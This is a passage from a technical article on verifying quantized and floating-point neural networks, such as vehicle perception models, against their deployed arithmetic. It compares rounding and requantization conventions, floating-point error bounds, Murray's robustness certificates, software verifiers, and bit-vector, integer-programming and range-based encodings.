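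ONNX Runtime's *Fix INT32 bias overflow in QOperator INT8 symmetric quantization* deals with bias scales so small that the integer bias no longer fits in 32 bits. ONNX Runtime now adjusts the weight scale and requantizes the weights, so the final integers can differ from those an engineer would calculate from the trained weights. The record should therefore use the integers in the build.

Accumulators can also overflow. ONNX's *QLinearMatMul*, the quantized matrix multiplication, permits this "if and only if in 32 bits", but does not specify whether the register wraps around or stops at its limit. The safest approach is to prove that overflow cannot happen, by checking that the register can hold the sum of the bias's absolute value and the largest possible absolute value of each product. The example neuron's score stays far below the 32-bit limit but can exceed 32,767, the maximum for a signed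 16-bit register. If such a register wrapped around, the neuron's largest score, at input (255, 0), would become −26,674, which would then be clamped to 0.

Fusion removes rounding steps that the network file appears to contain. Within certain groups of operations, such as a convolution followed by ReLU, Qualcomm's converter keeps values in higher precision until the group ends. A reference definition for such a group would be wrong if it rounded after the convolution.

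Preprocessing may also happen either in the application or in the network. Qualcomm's *Qairt Converter* has options for the input's layout, color encoding, scale and offset, so one build may expect RGB and another NV12, a video format. Two builds with identical weights would then give different outputs for the same input bytes.

### Rounding and bias in papers and in software

Published verification methods differ in how they model the steps between the accumulator and the output. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias and then apply a shift that rounds down, although they describe this step as rounding to the nearest value. Huang and colleagues rescale, add the bias, and then round to the nearest integer. Their constraints allow the result to be at most 0.5 above the unrounded value but less than 0.5 below it, so ties (values halfway between two integers) round up.

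*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) both use powers of two as scales. Both rescale the sum and the bias separately, add them, and round once. *Zonotopic Analysis* rounds ties to the even neighbor, while *QVIP* gives no rule for ties. *Zonotopic Analysis* also leaves the last layer's outputs unrounded. *QVIP* rounds them, which can make scores equal, and it then chooses the class that comes first in the list.

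The ONNX definitions also send ties to even. Here are the conventions side by side.

| Definition | Rescaling factor | Bias | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | Power of two | In the accumulator | Down |
| Huang and colleagues | Real number | After rescaling, as an integer | Nearest, ties up |
| Zhang and colleagues | Power of two | Rescaled separately, then added | Nearest, ties unspecified |
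| Debbas and colleagues | Power of two | Rescaled separately, then added | Nearest, ties to even |
| ONNX quantized operators | Calculated from the stored scales | In the accumulator | Nearest, ties to even |
| Google, for LiteRT | Representation unspecified | In the accumulator | Unspecified |

The equations of Huang and colleagues add a bias already rounded to the output's scale. Two of PyTorch's kernel libraries handle the bias differently, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*. FBGEMM adds an unquantized bias to the result of the matrix multiplication, while QNNPACK adds a 32-bit integer bias to the intermediate sum. Huang and colleagues' claim that their method is the first to capture precisely the scheme that PyTorch and TensorFlow use is therefore too strong for the bias.

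Implementations also represent the requantization factor in different ways. oneAPI's *Int8*, part of a specification for a neural-network kernel library, keeps scales in floating point. Sophgo's *Quantization*, part of a chip maker's compiler manual, replaces the factor with an integer multiplier and a right shift, so 0.1234 becomes 2,119,995,857 divided by 2^34. According to the manual, chips generally use 32-bit or 8-bit multipliers, and more bits represent the factor more accurately but slow the chip down. TinyMind's *Int8 Affine Quantization* describes a similar scheme with 31 fractional bits, a shift and a 32-bit accumulator.

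In the example neuron, the integer input (153, 101) gives an accumulator value of 18232. Dividing by 152.4 gives 119.63, which becomes 120 when rounded to the nearest integer and 119 when truncated. These integers represent 0.2824 and 0.28. If another class scores 0.281, the rounding rule determines which class has the higher score.

| Convention | (0, 0) | (153, 101) | (255, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
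| Exact quotient, before rounding | 42.5 | 119.63 | 254.501 |
| Rounded down | 42 | 119 | 254 |
| Nearest, ties to even | 42 | 120 | 255 |
| Nearest, ties up | 43 | 120 | 255 |
| Nearest, with a 32-bit multiplier | 43 | 120 | 255 |
| Nearest, with an 8-bit multiplier | 42 | 120 | 254 |
| Integer bias of 42 added after rescaling | 42 | 119 | 254 |
| Integer bias of 43 added after rescaling | 43 | 120 | 255 |

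At (0, 0), only the bias remains, and it lies exactly halfway between the output values 42 and 43. The nearest 32-bit multiplier is 1,803,660,807, with a shift of 38 bits. Together they give a scale very slightly above 1/152.4, so the product is just above 42.5 and rounds to 43 under either tie rule. The 8-bit multiplier, 215 with a shift of 15, gives a scale slightly below 1/152.4. At (255, 1), it produces 254.486, which is below the halfway point of 254.5, while the 32-bit multiplier produces a value above it. A record that specifies "nearest, ties to even" therefore determines the output only if it also gives the multiplier.

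When a quotient falls halfway between two integers, the result can depend on whether the zero point is added before or after rounding. ONNX adds it after rounding, whereas Huang and colleagues add it before. With ties rounded to even and a zero point of 1, a quotient of 2.5 becomes 3 under ONNX and 4 under Huang and colleagues' definition. *QLinearConvKernels*, the documentation of a set of convolution kernels, specifies the same order as ONNX and a 16-bit scale.

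Even the initial conversion of an input to an integer depends on the ONNX file's version. In newer versions of *QuantizeLinear*, the scale's format or a separate setting determines the precision of the division by the scale. In FP32, a quotient of 153.45 rounds to 153. In FP16, neighboring numbers near 153 are 0.125 apart, so the same quotient becomes 153.5 and then rounds to 154.

### Restating a requirement on the integer grid

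Requirements usually refer to real numbers, so the engineer has to translate them into the integers that the network receives. The translated region must contain every integer that any permitted real input can produce. For a range of values in one coordinate, the engineer need only pass both endpoints through the deployed quantization step and include the two results and every integer between them. This works because quantization never reverses the order of two numbers. Huang and colleagues quantize the bounds this way, and Debbas and colleagues do the same for the corners of the input box.

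Keeping only the grid points inside the real region can drop inputs. Suppose the radius around (0.6, 0.4) is 0.018. The first input then runs from 0.582 to 0.618, or from 148.41 to 157.59 in input steps. Quantizing the endpoints gives the correct range, 148 to 158, but only 149 to 157 lie inside the interval. Treating the second input the same way gives 121 cases in the correct region and 81 in the wrong one. The missing cases include (148, 107), where the score is lowest.

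Zhang and colleagues define robustness within a whole-number radius of the quantized input. This is a clear requirement on the integer network, but it may not cover the original real-valued requirement. For example, if x₁ = 0.598 and the radius is 0.02, the center quantizes to 152 and the interval's endpoints to 147 and 158. Rounding 0.02 × 255 to the nearest integer gives a radius of 5, which reaches only 157 and misses 158.

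For a camera, the requirement is easiest to state in raw pixel values, before preprocessing. If preprocessing treats each pixel separately, a table of 256 entries describes it completely. Resizing mixes neighboring pixels, so giving each resized pixel an independent range includes combinations that no camera image can produce. The verifier still covers every permitted input, but it may fail to prove a true property.

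The output condition must also be translated into integers. A score of at least 0.25 corresponds to at least 106.25 output steps, so the integer score must be 107 or more. Rounding the threshold down to 106 would accept a score of about 0.2494. If two class outputs share a scale and zero point, the requirement can compare their integers directly, but it must specify how ties are handled.

### Testing the definition against the chip

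Good test inputs produce different outputs under conventions that an engineer might have confused. In the example, (153, 101) distinguishes truncation from rounding to nearest, and (255, 0) reveals a 16-bit accumulator. For a larger layer, the engineer can look for inputs that put the accumulator just below, exactly at and just above a rounding boundary, and others that reach the clamping limits.

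Random testing is a poor substitute. Suppose the reference definition divides exactly by 152.4 and rounds ties to even, but the chip uses the 32-bit multiplier. The two disagree on 54 of the neuron's 65,536 possible inputs. A thousand random tests would miss all 54 about 44% of the time.

Testing every input is easy for this neuron. For a larger layer, it may still be possible to test the requantization step for every accumulator value, because each output channel requantizes one integer at a time. However, a test program may use a different kernel from the vehicle's program. Exposing intermediate values helps locate a mismatch but can change the build, so the final comparison should run the release binary on the vehicle's chip and include preprocessing.

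Vendors' conformance tests provide useful evidence if they demand exact results. TOSA, the Tensor Operator Set Architecture, defines basic operations for neural-network hardware. An early version required exact agreement for networks made only of integer operations. For standard networks with floating-point operations, it required a report of the largest relative error. TOSA's design principles require integer operators to allow efficient bit-exact implementations on CPUs, GPUs and other hardware. Within a major version, TOSA keeps the operators' pseudocode and the conformance-test definitions fixed.

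TOSA has an exception for rescaling, though. Johnson's *RESCALE adding INEXACT_ROUND mode support and tests* changes the reference software to return the smallest and largest permitted integers for an inexact rounding mode. A chip passes if its answer falls between them, so passing does not identify the exact result. LiteRT's tests also allow tolerances for each operation. Google accepts that hardware may deviate slightly from the specification and says it cannot offer hard guarantees.

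Unless the tests cover every possible input, matching outputs do not prove that the chip implements the reference definition; that must be assumed or proved separately by analyzing the compiler and hardware. If the outputs match on a million independently drawn random inputs, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about three in a million for inputs drawn the same way. But one untested mismatch inside the verified region could be a counterexample to the verified property. Valot and colleagues define their bit-accurate level by equality on a dataset, so reaching that level does not prove equality on other inputs.

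### Standard meanings for networks and properties

Two projects aim to reduce how much of this each engineer must define alone. Many verifiers read the properties they check in a language called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, users could not specify whether a network computes with real, floating-point or integer numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a number type to every input and output. The type `real` explicitly permits a verifier to treat the network as a real-valued function, with the acknowledgment that the result may not hold for the executed network.

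The language requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, and a constant such as 0.25 would not normally count as an integer, so a user must write integer requirements with integer thresholds, such as 107. The language also lets a user declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which helps when comparing a network with its quantized version. But it does not convert between types, so a user cannot directly compare an integer output with a floating-point one.

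VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the network's arithmetic to a "network theory", a set of definitions that gives mathematical meaning to the model format. Roy and colleagues checked the language's definition in Agda, a tool for computer-checked proofs, but ONNX has no formal semantics and their work does not supply one. An engineer could in principle build a network theory from the reference definition of a particular chip instead. The verifier takes the ONNX operator version from the model file, not the property file, so the evidence has to include both files.

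The ONNX community's Safe ONNX group, SONNX, is working on the missing definitions for a subset of ONNX. Jenn's *SONNX*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes the group's initial results and the limits of ordinary ONNX for certification. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI* (2026), the members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. Their method is to write a mathematical specification and a lower-level implementation for each operator, and prove that the implementation follows the specification. Engineers can then test optimized code against the verified implementation.

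SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* contains specifications and proofs for Why3, a program-verification tool, and C code generated from them. Its guide lists addition, convolution, matrix multiplication and sigmoid, but no quantized operators. Roy and colleagues report that, as of 2026, the working group, formed in 2024, had not announced a release date for the safety profile. An engineer working on an 8-bit vehicle network today still has to write and test the requantization rules for that particular build.

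## Proving properties of networks that run in floating point

A proof about a floating-point program has to account for the program's rounding. This applies to networks that run entirely in FP16, BF16 or FP8, and to the floating-point layers that remain in "8-bit" networks.

One of the two main ways to prove a property of a floating-point network is to calculate a bound on the total rounding error and require the property to hold by a margin larger than that bound. The other is to model every operation of the program bit by bit, which is exact but so far works only for very small networks.

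### How much one operation can round

The standard model describes each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, written "op", by comparing it with exact arithmetic:

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ) + η, where |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a

Here fl(x op y) is the number the chip returns. The model assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest representable number and that the result does not overflow. The unit roundoff u is 2^−p for a format with p significant bits, which is 1/2048 for FP16. In the earlier FP16 sum 2,048 + 1, losing the 1 gives a relative error of 1/2049, just under u.

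The extra term η covers products and quotients very close to zero, where the representable numbers are evenly spaced and the relative error can reach 100%. In FP16, 2^−13 times 2^−13 is 2^−26, which rounds to 0. The absolute error cannot exceed a, which is half the smallest positive number in the format (2^−25 in FP16 and 2^−150 in FP32). Additions and subtractions don't need this term.

### A bound for every order of addition

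Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, whatever the order, and each number passes through at most n − 1 of them. Each addition multiplies its result by some factor 1 + δ. The computed sum is therefore the exact sum with every number multiplied by at most n − 1 such factors, so the error is at most

((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

This error bound holds for any order in which the chip adds the numbers. For example, when a program sums 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision, the bound is just over 2, and starting with 2^53 gives an error of exactly 2.

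A neuron multiplies before it adds, so each term is rounded once more and n replaces n − 1. (This is why the allowance given earlier for the same three numbers was about 3.) *Improved Error Bounds for Inner Products in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Jeannerod and Rump, 2013) proves that the simpler factor n·u is also valid for any order of addition and any n, if nothing underflows or overflows. The table shows this factor as a percentage of the sum of the products' absolute values.

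| Terms | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00006% | 0.49% | 3.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.0006% | 4.9% | 39% | 625% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 49% | 391% | 6,250% |
| 3,072 | 0.018% | 150% | 1,200% | 19,200% |

The last row uses the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. These are worst cases, in which all the rounding errors are in the same direction. But a limit above 100% is useless in a proof, because it exceeds the largest value the sum could have.

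The limits in the table apply if the chip also accumulates in the format shown. The product of two FP16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so it fits exactly in FP32. If the chip adds these products in FP32 and rounds only the total to FP16, the limit for 3,072 terms falls from 150% to about 0.02%, plus at most 0.05% of the result for the final rounding. The reference definition therefore has to include the accumulator's format as well as the layer's.

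### Murray's certification method

Murray uses the bound to certify robustness for networks of fully connected layers. He starts from Tobler and colleagues' test, which requires the margin at an input x to exceed L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius. Distance is Euclidean, so the region is a ball instead of a box.

A floating-point program has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and give outputs that differ by a fixed amount. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant L of the real-valued network and separately bounds how far the deployed network's output can differ from that network's output anywhere in the region.

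The first step is to calculate L from the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. An underestimate would make the certificate unsound. Tobler and colleagues avoid this by using exact fractions, but their method takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the same iteration in double precision and adds a proved allowance for its rounding errors, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

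The method then works forward through the layers, carrying two limits. One, r, limits the length of the vector of values in the real-valued network. The other, D, limits the distance between that vector and the deployed network's. For a ReLU layer with n inputs:

r_new = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) D + κ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖ + a small term for underflow

Initially, r is ‖x‖ + ε, which covers every input in the region, and D is 0. The matrix |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries, and κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 allows for n roundings in the weighted sum and one when the chip adds the bias. The first part of D_new carries forward the earlier deviation, and the rest is new rounding error.

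The rounding model fails if any value overflows, so the method checks each layer for overflow before calculating its D. Since r + D bounds the layer's actual input, it also bounds every product and sum. These must stay below the largest number in the format, which is 65,504 in FP16.

Finally, the certificate requires, for every rival class,

margin at x − L·ε − E_center − E_region > 0

The margin at x is the one the deployed network produces. Because L applies only to the real-valued network, the proof first converts the deployed margin at x to the real-valued one, then uses L to bound the real-valued margin at any other input in the region, and finally converts that bound to one on the deployed margin. Each of the two conversions adds an error term.

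Here is the calculation for the example neuron at (0.6, 0.4), with a radius of 0.02 and the rival's constant score of 0.25. The weights, bias and inputs are the nearest values in each format, and the result of every operation is rounded to that format.

| | FP16 | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at the center | 0.0300 | 0.0293 | 0.0313 |
| L·ε | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 0.0118 |
| E_center + E_region | 0.0013 | 0.0108 | 0.1951 |
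| Left over | 0.0170 | 0.0068 | −0.1756 |

The neuron is certified in FP16 and BF16. The FP8 result is inconclusive because the true errors may be much smaller than the limit.

The same bound applies to a floating-point layer inside an integer network. In FP16, the neuron's error is at most 0.0007, which is about 0.3 output steps (one step is 0.6/255), so the quantized result is at most one integer away from the exact one. A verifier for the integer layers can allow both integers wherever the unrounded value lies within 0.3 steps of a rounding boundary.

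### What the certificate costs

Murray tested the method on six networks running in FP32. Three are the image classifiers from his counterexample searches, two are for handwritten characters (EMNIST), and one is for particle-physics data (HIGGS). The table shows the percentage of test inputs the method certified.

| Network | Real arithmetic | FP32, standard | FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
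| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision, which engineers can do before release. It replaces the worst-case deviation at x with the measured difference between the two runs, plus a tiny error bound for the double-precision run. The measured sizes of the intermediate values also tighten r across the region.

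CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. Murray attributes this to the ratio of the input vector's length to the radius, which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the input's length, while L·ε grows with the radius. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. A camera image has many more pixels than a CIFAR-10 image, so a vehicle network could lose even more at a similar radius. Wider layers also increase the loss. Going from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer on HIGGS raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points, though measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

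The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted. It certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with altered biases. It also certified nothing in FP16 for any network, and it rejects the CIFAR-10 network in that format because n·u is 1.5.

### Comparison with ERAN

Murray knows of only one other public verifier that accounts for floating-point execution and has worked on networks of this size, ERAN from ETH Zürich. Its GPU component, GPUPoly, tracks linear bounds for each neuron. In its original FP32 setting, where its own calculations are also in FP32, GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks.

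Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to calculate in double precision while allowing for FP32 rounding in each product. The modified version ignores FP32 rounding in additions, which makes it unsound but favors it in the comparison. GPUPoly also had to verify only a box inside Murray's ball. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified, using measurements for Murray's FP32 results.

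| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, FP32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single error term from the margin. Murray's method is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-center GPU. Neither method verified anything in FP16.

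The choice of networks probably helps Murray's method, because all of them were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. An ordinary vehicle network could have much larger constants, and the method might then certify very little even in real arithmetic.

### What the theorem covers

Murray checked all the numbered theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proofs build on the *LAProof* library (Kellison, Appel and colleagues, 2023) and take standard properties of spectral norms as axioms. The roughly 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates have not been proved correct, but their real-arithmetic core gives exactly the same outputs as Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on the three networks that both used.

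| Feature of the execution | Status |
|---|---|
| Additions in any order | Covered on paper; machine-checked only for sequential order |
| Very small results replaced by zero | Covered by a paper extension, not machine-checked |
| Ordinary convolution | Probably covered, given upper bounds on its spectral norms |
| Winograd convolution | Not covered |
| FP16 products accumulated in FP32 | Future work |
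| Fused operators and hardware-specific kernels | Future work |
| Sigmoid, tanh and other activations that round | Not covered |
| Residual connections and unfolded batch normalization | Not covered; each should need one more error term |

Replacing very small results with zero is common. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in FP32 and provides no supported way to turn it off.

A fused multiply-add rounds once, while a separate multiply and add round twice, so the sum bound should still hold. Kellison and colleagues have a separate machine-checked accuracy proof for sums computed with fused multiply-adds. Winograd convolution is a bigger problem because it computes different products rather than reordering the same ones. If TensorRT selects a Winograd kernel, the certificate does not apply to that build.

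Activation functions that introduce rounding error would need their own error bounds. Bonnot, Boyer and colleagues (2024) obtained a machine-checked bound of this kind for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a common function in machine learning.

### Verifying the C code itself

Error bounds assume the worst case at every step. Software verifiers can avoid this by representing each floating-point operation in the program's code bit by bit. They then search for an input that violates an assertion, or try to prove that none exists.

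Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains an assertion that is known to hold (450 programs) or fail (462). One false assertion is that the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. This is true for real numbers, but in FP32 the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

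Manino and colleagues found the right answers for single functions by trying every FP32 input. Many of the network tests were built so that their answers are known. For the networks taken from the annual verification competition, they reran each counterexample on the C code and dropped two of the 208 violated properties because their counterexamples no longer worked. They had to trust the real-valued verifiers for the properties reported as true.

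Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | False proofs | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
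| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo was the only tool in the table that produced false proofs, which are more dangerous than false alarms. However, ESBMC's 2025 version gave ten false proofs on the same programs, so the absence of false proofs in one version does not guarantee their absence in the next. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs, compared with 162 for the version in the table.

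Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose accuracy the C standard leaves to the implementation. When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5.

The tools did best on single layers with two to ten values, solving 42% of these programs on average. On two groups of networks from the verification competition, with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, only CBMC solved anything. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tests on networks with two residual layers. For layers wider than four neurons, it found counterexamples but no proofs.

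A proof about C source code also depends on the code's order of operations. If the C code only models an accelerator's program, it has to reproduce the accelerator's order. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools such as FPRev that recover this order from running systems.

Another option is to prove an error bound for a C routine once and reuse it. Toccata's *Scalar product of vectors using floating-point numbers* proves one for a double-precision routine. The bound rises from 9.4 × 10^−16 for 10 terms to 5.7 × 10^−14 for 1,000. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, LAProof now includes proofs that C programs for dense and sparse matrices implement their specified algorithms. Murray's theorems use the same library, so such proofs could in principle connect his certificate to C code.

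*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes automatic tools for shorter calculations, such as PRECiSA, which also bounds the error when rounding makes a program take a different branch.

### Interval constraints

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) addresses rounding inside the verifier. Its GPU solver, JET, uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding. JET works forward from the input region and backward from the violation it is looking for, shrinking intervals and discarding regions that cannot contain a counterexample. It tests the midpoint of each remaining region and splits the region in two if the midpoint is not a counterexample. If it reaches its precision limit without an answer, it returns "unknown".

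JET's constraints describe the real-valued network, so its proofs do not cover the failures that Szász and colleagues found in deployed networks. Adding the rounding model's error terms to each constraint could address this, but it would widen the intervals.

In a preliminary test on nine small networks, JET found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on the other seven, so it proved no properties. With its attack-based search turned off, the CPU version of α,β-CROWN wrongly reported the two networks with counterexamples as safe. The GPU version of PyRAT, which lacks the outward rounding of its CPU version, made the same error on both.

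### Choosing a method by network size

For a function with one input, exhaustive testing is often the simplest choice. FP16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, and Manino and colleagues showed that testing all of FP32's roughly four billion is also practical. Software verifiers suit layers with up to about ten values and networks with a few dozen neurons, provided their answers are checked on programs with known results.

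Murray's method is the most practical of these approaches for larger FP32 networks. His smallest network has 216,000 parameters, more than the largest in Manino and colleagues' tests, and his widest has about 4.2 million. To verify a vehicle network, the method would need to be extended to handle convolutions and other layers, and the network would probably need to be trained in a way that limits its Lipschitz constants.

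In FP16, the method's limits are too large for useful certification, even for Murray's small image classifiers. Accumulating in FP32 could reduce them enough, but the theorem would first have to cover the accumulator's actual rounding rules. For now, an engineer who needs a proof for a large FP16 layer may do better to run that layer in FP32 or convert it to integers.

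## Verifying the integer network directly

Verifying an integer network requires no allowance for rounding error, because the network's reference definition specifies rounding exactly. A verifier can search for an integer input that lies in the region and violates the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for the integer network.

For the example neuron, a short program can try all 121 integer inputs in the square around (0.6, 0.4). This is infeasible for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or change by one gray level in either direction, the number of possible images has 375 digits. Verifiers therefore analyze all the inputs together, using bit-vector formulas, integer linear programs or value ranges.

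### Bit-vector formulas

A bit-vector formula describes the network as a digital circuit in which every integer has a fixed number of bits. For the example neuron, the unknowns are two 8-bit inputs, q₁ and q₂. The formula sets the accumulator equal to 127q₁ − 76q₂ + 6477, describes the rescaling, rounding and clamping, and includes the condition that the output violates the requirement. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver replaces the additions and multiplications with logic gates and looks for a counterexample, which is a set of bit values that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds.

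This form suits hardware well. An accumulator that is too narrow, for example, wraps around in the formula just as it would on a chip. The drawback is the size of the circuit. Henzinger and colleagues rescale by shifting, which only drops the lowest bits, but modeling a chip that rescales with a 32-bit multiplier adds a large multiplication circuit to the formula for every neuron.

Giacobbe and colleagues used this approach for networks with several bits per number, and Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller in three ways. They calculated the range of each value in advance and deleted any part of the clamp that could never take effect. They also gave each accumulator only the bits it needed. The example neuron would usually get 18 bits, but 17 are enough for its full range and 16 for the square. Finally, they reused products, computing 6x as 3x shifted by one bit.

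The ranges and the simpler clamps matter most. With everything enabled, the method solved 81.3% of the MNIST problems. Without the range calculation it solved 27.4%, and without the clamp simplification 22.5%. Dropping either of the other two lowered the full method's result by less than one percentage point.

In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Sena, Song and colleagues apply the software verification described earlier for floating-point C programs to fixed-point code as well. They report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. They replace functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables.

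### Integer linear programs

An integer linear program is a set of linear inequalities in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Rounding and clamping are not linear, so the encoding has to express them indirectly. Huang and colleagues use two inequalities for rounding. If v is the rescaled accumulator and u is the rounded result, then:

u − v ≤ 0.5

v − u ≤ 0.5 − ε

The small positive constant ε is there because these solvers usually support "at most" but not "less than". Since u must be a whole number, only one value fits. If v is 119.13, for instance, u has to be 119.

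For the example neuron, v is the accumulator a divided by 152.4, which is the same as 5a/762. Multiplying both inequalities by 762 gives:

762u − 5a ≤ 381

5a − 762u ≤ 380

The left-hand sides are always whole numbers, so "at most 380" means the same as "less than 381". This corresponds to ε = 1/762.

Clamping takes two steps, z = max(u, 0) and y = min(z, 255). Each needs a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

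z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u + M(1 − b), z ≤ Mb

y ≤ z, y ≤ 255, y ≥ z − Mc, y ≥ 255 − M(1 − c)

These inequalities force z to equal u when b is 1 and to equal 0 when b is 0. Likewise, y equals 255 when c is 1 and equals z when c is 0. In each case, M makes the inequalities for the other choice too loose to have any effect. M = 255 is large enough because u is always between −85 and 255.

The requirement is that the pedestrian score stays at or above the rival's 0.25 throughout the square, which means y ≥ 107 for q₁ from 148 to 158 and q₂ from 97 to 107. The solver receives the opposite condition, y ≤ 106, and looks for a solution. The following steps show that none exists:

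1. The smallest accumulator value is 127 × 148 − 76 × 107 + 6477 = 17141, so a ≥ 17141.
2. The second rounding inequality gives 762u ≥ 5 × 17141 − 380 = 85325. Since u is a whole number, u ≥ 112.
3. Since z ≥ u, z is at least 112. If c is 0, y equals z, and if c is 1, y equals 255. Neither is compatible with y ≤ 106.

When the query is y ≤ 112 instead, the solver returns (148, 107), the input at which the integer network's output falls below the real-valued minimum of 0.264.

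Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, uses one binary variable for each value a neuron can output and requires exactly one of them to be 1. An 8-bit neuron could need 256 variables, but a range calculation removes most of them. In the square, the example neuron can output only values from 112 to 126, so it needs 15 variables. This encoding works for any function made of flat steps, so it could in principle also represent a quantized sigmoid stored as a 256-entry table.

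Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, model chips that shift and round down. Their encoding requires the integer u to be at most v and at least v minus a constant slightly below 1. For example, shifting 55 right by two places divides it by 4, so v is 13.75 before rounding. With a constant of 0.75, u must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13.

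### Passing value ranges through the network

Range propagation is interval arithmetic applied to the integer steps. In the square, the accumulator lies between 17141 and 19171. Rescaling gives 112.47 to 125.79, and rounding gives 112 to 126. As with input ranges, it is enough to round and clamp the two ends. The lower bound of 112 is above 107, so the range proves the requirement without a solver.

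The limits become loose in deeper networks because plain ranges don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose a later layer subtracts the neuron's output from an identical copy. The result is always 0, but two ranges of 112 to 126 give a difference from −14 to 14. A zonotope is a more detailed range that stores each value as a linear formula in the inputs plus error terms. The two copies have the same formula before rounding, so the formulas cancel. Only the two rounding errors remain, each up to half a step, so the zonotope limits the difference to between −1 and 1. The 2026 method by Debbas and colleagues uses zonotopes and handles rounding and clamping in one step.

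Huang and colleagues reuse Marabou, a verifier built for real-valued networks. They rewrite the clamp as two ReLUs, z = ReLU(u) and y = 255 − ReLU(255 − z), and encode rounding with the same two inequalities they use in their integer program.

Range propagation is sound but incomplete. Even when it can't prove a property, the bounds it computes simplify the integer program. In the square, u is always between 112 and 126, so b must be 1 and c must be 0, which leaves no clamping decisions for the solver.

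Huang and colleagues' tool EQV combines ranges and integer programs with a search for counterexamples. The search follows the network's gradient toward a different class. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it gives the search no direction. EQV therefore calculates every value with rounding, but treats the gradient of each rounding step as 1 when computing the network's gradient.

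### What the tools have verified

Most published results concern small classifiers for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Radii are measured in integer input steps, which are gray levels for an 8-bit image. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. The table compares their improved formulas with the earlier ones of Giacobbe and colleagues, both run with the same modern solver for the underlying logic.

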